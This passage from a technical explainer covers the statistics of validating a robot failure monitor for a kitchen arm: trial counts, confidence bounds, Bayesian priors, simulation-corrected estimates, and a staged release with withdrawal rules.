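For 15 of 18, this gives 61% to 94%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and systems for robots, recommends either method over the usual normal approximation when a rate is close to 0 or 1. It also warns that such bounds do not account for distribution shift.

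*RoboMonitor* had no false triggers in 40 trials, which puts an upper limit of about 7% on its false-trigger rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 40 trials is $(1-p)^{40}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 7.2\%$. But a false-alarm rate counts only rollouts without a failure. The 18 failures leave at least 22 such trials, and with 22 the upper limit is about 13%.

Agia's real-world test of the video monitor included ten failures and ten successes. The monitor detected nine of the ten failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 99.7%. It raised no false alarms in the ten successes, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

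Samples of this size are normal in robotics. Of the 113 papers covered in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 89 reported real-robot experiments, but 19 of these gave no number of trials. Among those that gave a number per task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common was 10. At 20 trials each, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a margin of error of about 30 points either way for a success rate near 50% measured over 10 episodes, and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

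The same survey describes a stricter practice at the Toyota Research Institute, which runs 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition. The rollouts are in random order, and the evaluators aren't told which policy is running. A monitor's test could use similar blinding by having people label failures without seeing the alarms.

### Why more episodes do not replace more sites

All these intervals assume independent trials, but attempts in one kitchen share its lighting, camera mounting and objects. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same kitchen. A test with $m$ attempts in each of $K$ kitchens then carries as much information as

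$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With ten kitchens, 100 attempts in each and $\rho = 0.1$, the 1,000 attempts are worth 92. Increasing the number to 1,000 attempts per kitchen raises this only to 99, whereas ten further kitchens with 100 attempts each raise it to 183. In a single kitchen the figure can never exceed ten, and the developer could not even estimate $\rho$.

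Attempts within a site can also depend on one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark, robots work through industrial jobs without a reset, so each job starts from whatever the last one left behind. The paper therefore treats the whole run as the statistical unit, and cautions that methods that correct for such dependence can be unreliable with few runs. A canteen arm that works all morning without anyone tidying up also produces dependent attempts.

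### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 99% of failures. A monitor that detects exactly 99% would catch $n$ independent failures in a row with probability $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. To support the claim, the monitor must therefore catch 299 independent failures without a miss.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no violation | With one violation |
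|---|---|---|
| **At least 90%** | 29 | 46 |
| **At least 95%** | 59 | 93 |
| **At least 99%** | 299 | 473 |

A monitor has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. With a true detection rate of 99.5%, which is half the permitted miss rate, it would detect all 299 failures only 22% of the time. At 99.9%, it would pass 74% of the time. The developer also has to fix the rules before testing, because restarting the count after every miss would eventually produce 299 detections in a row even with a monitor that fell short of the claim.

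Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem because they account for every look at the data. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing policies, which needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same error rates. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such comparisons to scores with partial credit. These methods can help a developer choose between two monitors, but supporting a claim of a very low miss rate still requires many failures.

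The same arithmetic applies to sites. To claim that at least 95% of kitchens are acceptable, the developer needs to test 59 kitchens, chosen at random from all those the claim covers, and find every one acceptable. Customers who volunteer may have unusually tidy kitchens, and no formula corrects for this bias.

"Acceptable" also needs a definition that a limited test can check. It could mean that the monitor catches all of 20 staged stalls. A kitchen where the monitor misses 10% of stalls in the long run would still pass with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The 59 sites therefore support a claim about the share of kitchens that would pass this test, which is weaker than a claim about the true miss rate in each kitchen.

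### A rate of one in a million hours

For dangerous failures that occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Showing a rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour, the upper limit of PFH_D for performance level d, therefore takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 robot-years. With one failure, the test takes about 4.7 million hours. The standards do not require such a test, but their hardware calculation leaves out a network's errors, so a developer claiming this rate for the whole function would need evidence beyond that calculation.

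Testers can shorten the test by staging stalls instead of waiting for them. If the arm stalls and leaves the burner on once in 1,000 hours, 3 million hours contain about 3,000 stalls. Staging that many at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and detecting them all would show a miss rate below 0.1%. The claim then also assumes that the natural stall rate is known and that the staged stalls resemble natural ones.

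In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Some aircraft functions require rates around $10^{-9}$ per hour, and demonstrating such a rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. They also argued that models cannot establish these rates by extrapolating from the faults found so far, because the rates are too far beyond the data. They accepted that combining several versions of a program would help if the versions failed independently, but argued that showing independence at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the failure rate directly.

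The argument is weaker at $10^{-6}$. A fleet of 1,000 robots in continuous use would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, if nobody changed the software during that time. But those robots would already be working around people, so the evidence would come too late to justify their release.

### What prior evidence can contribute

Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the testing needed by using earlier evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains how it differs from the classical calculations above. A classical 95% claim means that, if the system were worse than claimed, it would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. A Bayesian claim gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, but it requires a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate was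 before the test.

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. The method therefore asks for one limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some value $g$, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the prior confidence is $\theta$, the rate to be shown is $b$, which is larger than $g$, and the test lasts $T$ hours without a failure. The least favourable prior puts the share $\theta$ exactly at $g$ and the rest just above $b$. The final confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is then at least

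$$\frac{\theta e^{-gT}}{\theta e^{-gT} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}.$$

The table shows how much testing this takes for $b = 10^{-6}$, $g = 10^{-7}$ and a final confidence of 95%.

| Prior confidence in a rate below $10^{-7}$ | Failure-free hours still needed | Robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3.3 million | 373 |
| **80%** | 1.7 million | 198 |
| **90%** | 0.83 million | 95 |
| **95%** | none | none |

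A strong prior greatly shortens the test. But the last row shows that the prior can replace the test entirely, so an assessor has to examine it as critically as the test results. Getting 90% confidence in a failure rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour from failure-free operation alone would take 23 million hours, far longer than the test the prior is meant to shorten. The prior therefore has to come from other evidence, such as a proof or a long record with very similar systems. A timer and a valve may have such evidence, but a network has no proof of correctness, and its record in other kitchens counts only to the extent that the new kitchen resembles them.

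The prior matters even more when testing produces failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also calls for a lower bound on the failure rate. Without one, the least favourable prior could put the optimistic share of its probability at a failure rate of zero, and a single observed failure would then reduce confidence to zero.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests in which one failure changes the probability of the next. This matters when a robot makes several attempts in the same disturbed scene.

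### Simulation and staged failures

A simulator can produce thousands of stalls overnight, but its results can differ greatly from the real robot's. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case from AutoEval, an automated test station, in which one policy succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones.

Simulators also contain errors that don't show up in a summary figure. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Such scenes would also make a monitor's measured false-alarm rate too low, because a rollout that ends after 0.3 seconds leaves hardly any time for an alarm.

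A combination of real and simulated trials can correct a simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each of $n$ real trials with a simulation of the same situation and then run $N$ further simulations. With $Y_i$ for the real result and $f_i$ for the simulated one, the simplest version of their estimate is

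$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose a monitor misses 4% of the failures in the additional simulations. In 60 paired trials, it misses 15% of failures in reality and 5% in simulation. Adding the difference of 10 percentage points to the 4% gives an estimated real miss rate of 14%.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on policies rather than monitors. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, they used 60 paired trials with different objects and up to 700 additional simulations. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the width of the 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure of hardware trials saved, matching this with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they removed one starting position for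 that policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

Even unlimited simulation would leave some uncertainty, because the correction still depends on the 60 real trials. This is a serious limitation when misses are rare. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the 60 pairs will probably contain no real misses, so they will provide little information about how often the simulator fails to reproduce one. The guarantee also requires the real and additional simulated objects to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues met this condition only approximately, because they had about 120 real objects and took the additional simulated ones from another library.

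Staged failures on the real robot avoid the simulator's errors but can look different from natural ones. *RoboMonitor*'s offline test set mixed failed policy rollouts with errors that people produced by steering the robot remotely. A person may move the arm in ways a stuck policy never would, and a monitor could learn to recognise those movements. It is better to recreate the cause of a failure, for example by leaving a drawer open, and let the policy stall by itself. The tester still decides how often each kind of failure occurs, so the overall detection rate needs to be reweighted to match the mix of failures found in use.

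Testers can also save trials by using the results so far to choose informative conditions to test next. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for camera position, table height and object position, with a budget of 100 real trials. Conditions chosen this way are useful for finding weaknesses before the final test, but they are not a random sample of normal use, so the simple intervals above do not apply to them.

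### A staged release

Some evidence can only be collected in the new kitchen, so the monitor should gain influence there gradually. The stages for the canteen arm could be as follows.

| Stage | What the monitor may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| **Shadow running** | Record alarms that nothing acts on | Staff have labelled enough successes and failures for calibration |
| **On-site calibration** | Still only record | After a new threshold is set: at most 5 false alarms in 103 new successes and no miss in 29 staged stalls |
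| **Limited operation** | Start recoveries at one workstation, with trained staff present | Recoveries create no hazard, and error counts stay within their limits |
| **Normal operation** | Act on all tasks covered by the tests | Continues only while the limits hold |

In shadow running, every attempt continues to its end, so staff can count both false alarms and misses. They learn nothing about the recoveries at this stage, so limited operation follows.

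If the attempts are independent, passing the calibration stage shows that the monitor's false-alarm rate in this kitchen is below 10% and its detection rate is above 90%, each at 95% confidence. Spreading the attempts over several days and times makes independence a more reasonable assumption. An adequate monitor can still fail, since one with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise more than five false alarms in 103 successful attempts about 41% of the time.

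*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method for autonomous vehicles that can also help decide how fast to expand a monitor's use. It ties each stage of a release to a conservative estimate of the chance that the next period will pass without a failure. After only a short record without failures, the next stage must be short too. By the rule of three, 1,000 failure-free hours are compatible with a chance of failure as high as 26% in the next 100 hours, so the timer and other conventional protections have to stay in place throughout.

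Someone has to keep checking the monitor during normal operation. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, 200 successful attempts will produce ten false alarms on average, and 17 or more only about 2% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to investigate when the count reaches 17. To count false alarms, the operator has to let a random sample of harmless attempts continue after an alarm and see whether they succeed.

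Misses are harder to track. The timer reveals each dangerous stall that the monitor missed, but if such stalls occur once per 1,000 hours, a single arm would take more than two years to produce 20. Combining records from many canteens is faster but can hide a canteen where the monitor has stopped working. Staff could instead stage a few stalls every month, with the gas supply closed by hand.

The manufacturer should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the release, while nobody has a reason to argue about a particular result:

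| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| **Someone moves or replaces the camera** | Return to shadow running and recalibrate |
| **The policy, monitor or recovery changes** | Repeat the offline tests, then all four stages |
| **17 or more false alarms in 200 successes** | Investigate, recalibrate and repeat the staged stalls |
| **8 or more misses in 20 stalls** | Withdraw the monitor's safety credit |
| **A recovery endangers someone** | Stop that recovery at every site |

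The limit of eight misses distinguishes well between a working and a failing monitor. A monitor that misses a sixth of stalls would reach the limit about 1% of the time, and one that misses 60% would reach it 98% of the time. If the safety case depends on the monitor's credit, withdrawing it also means the arm must stop using the burner until the manufacturer adds other protection.
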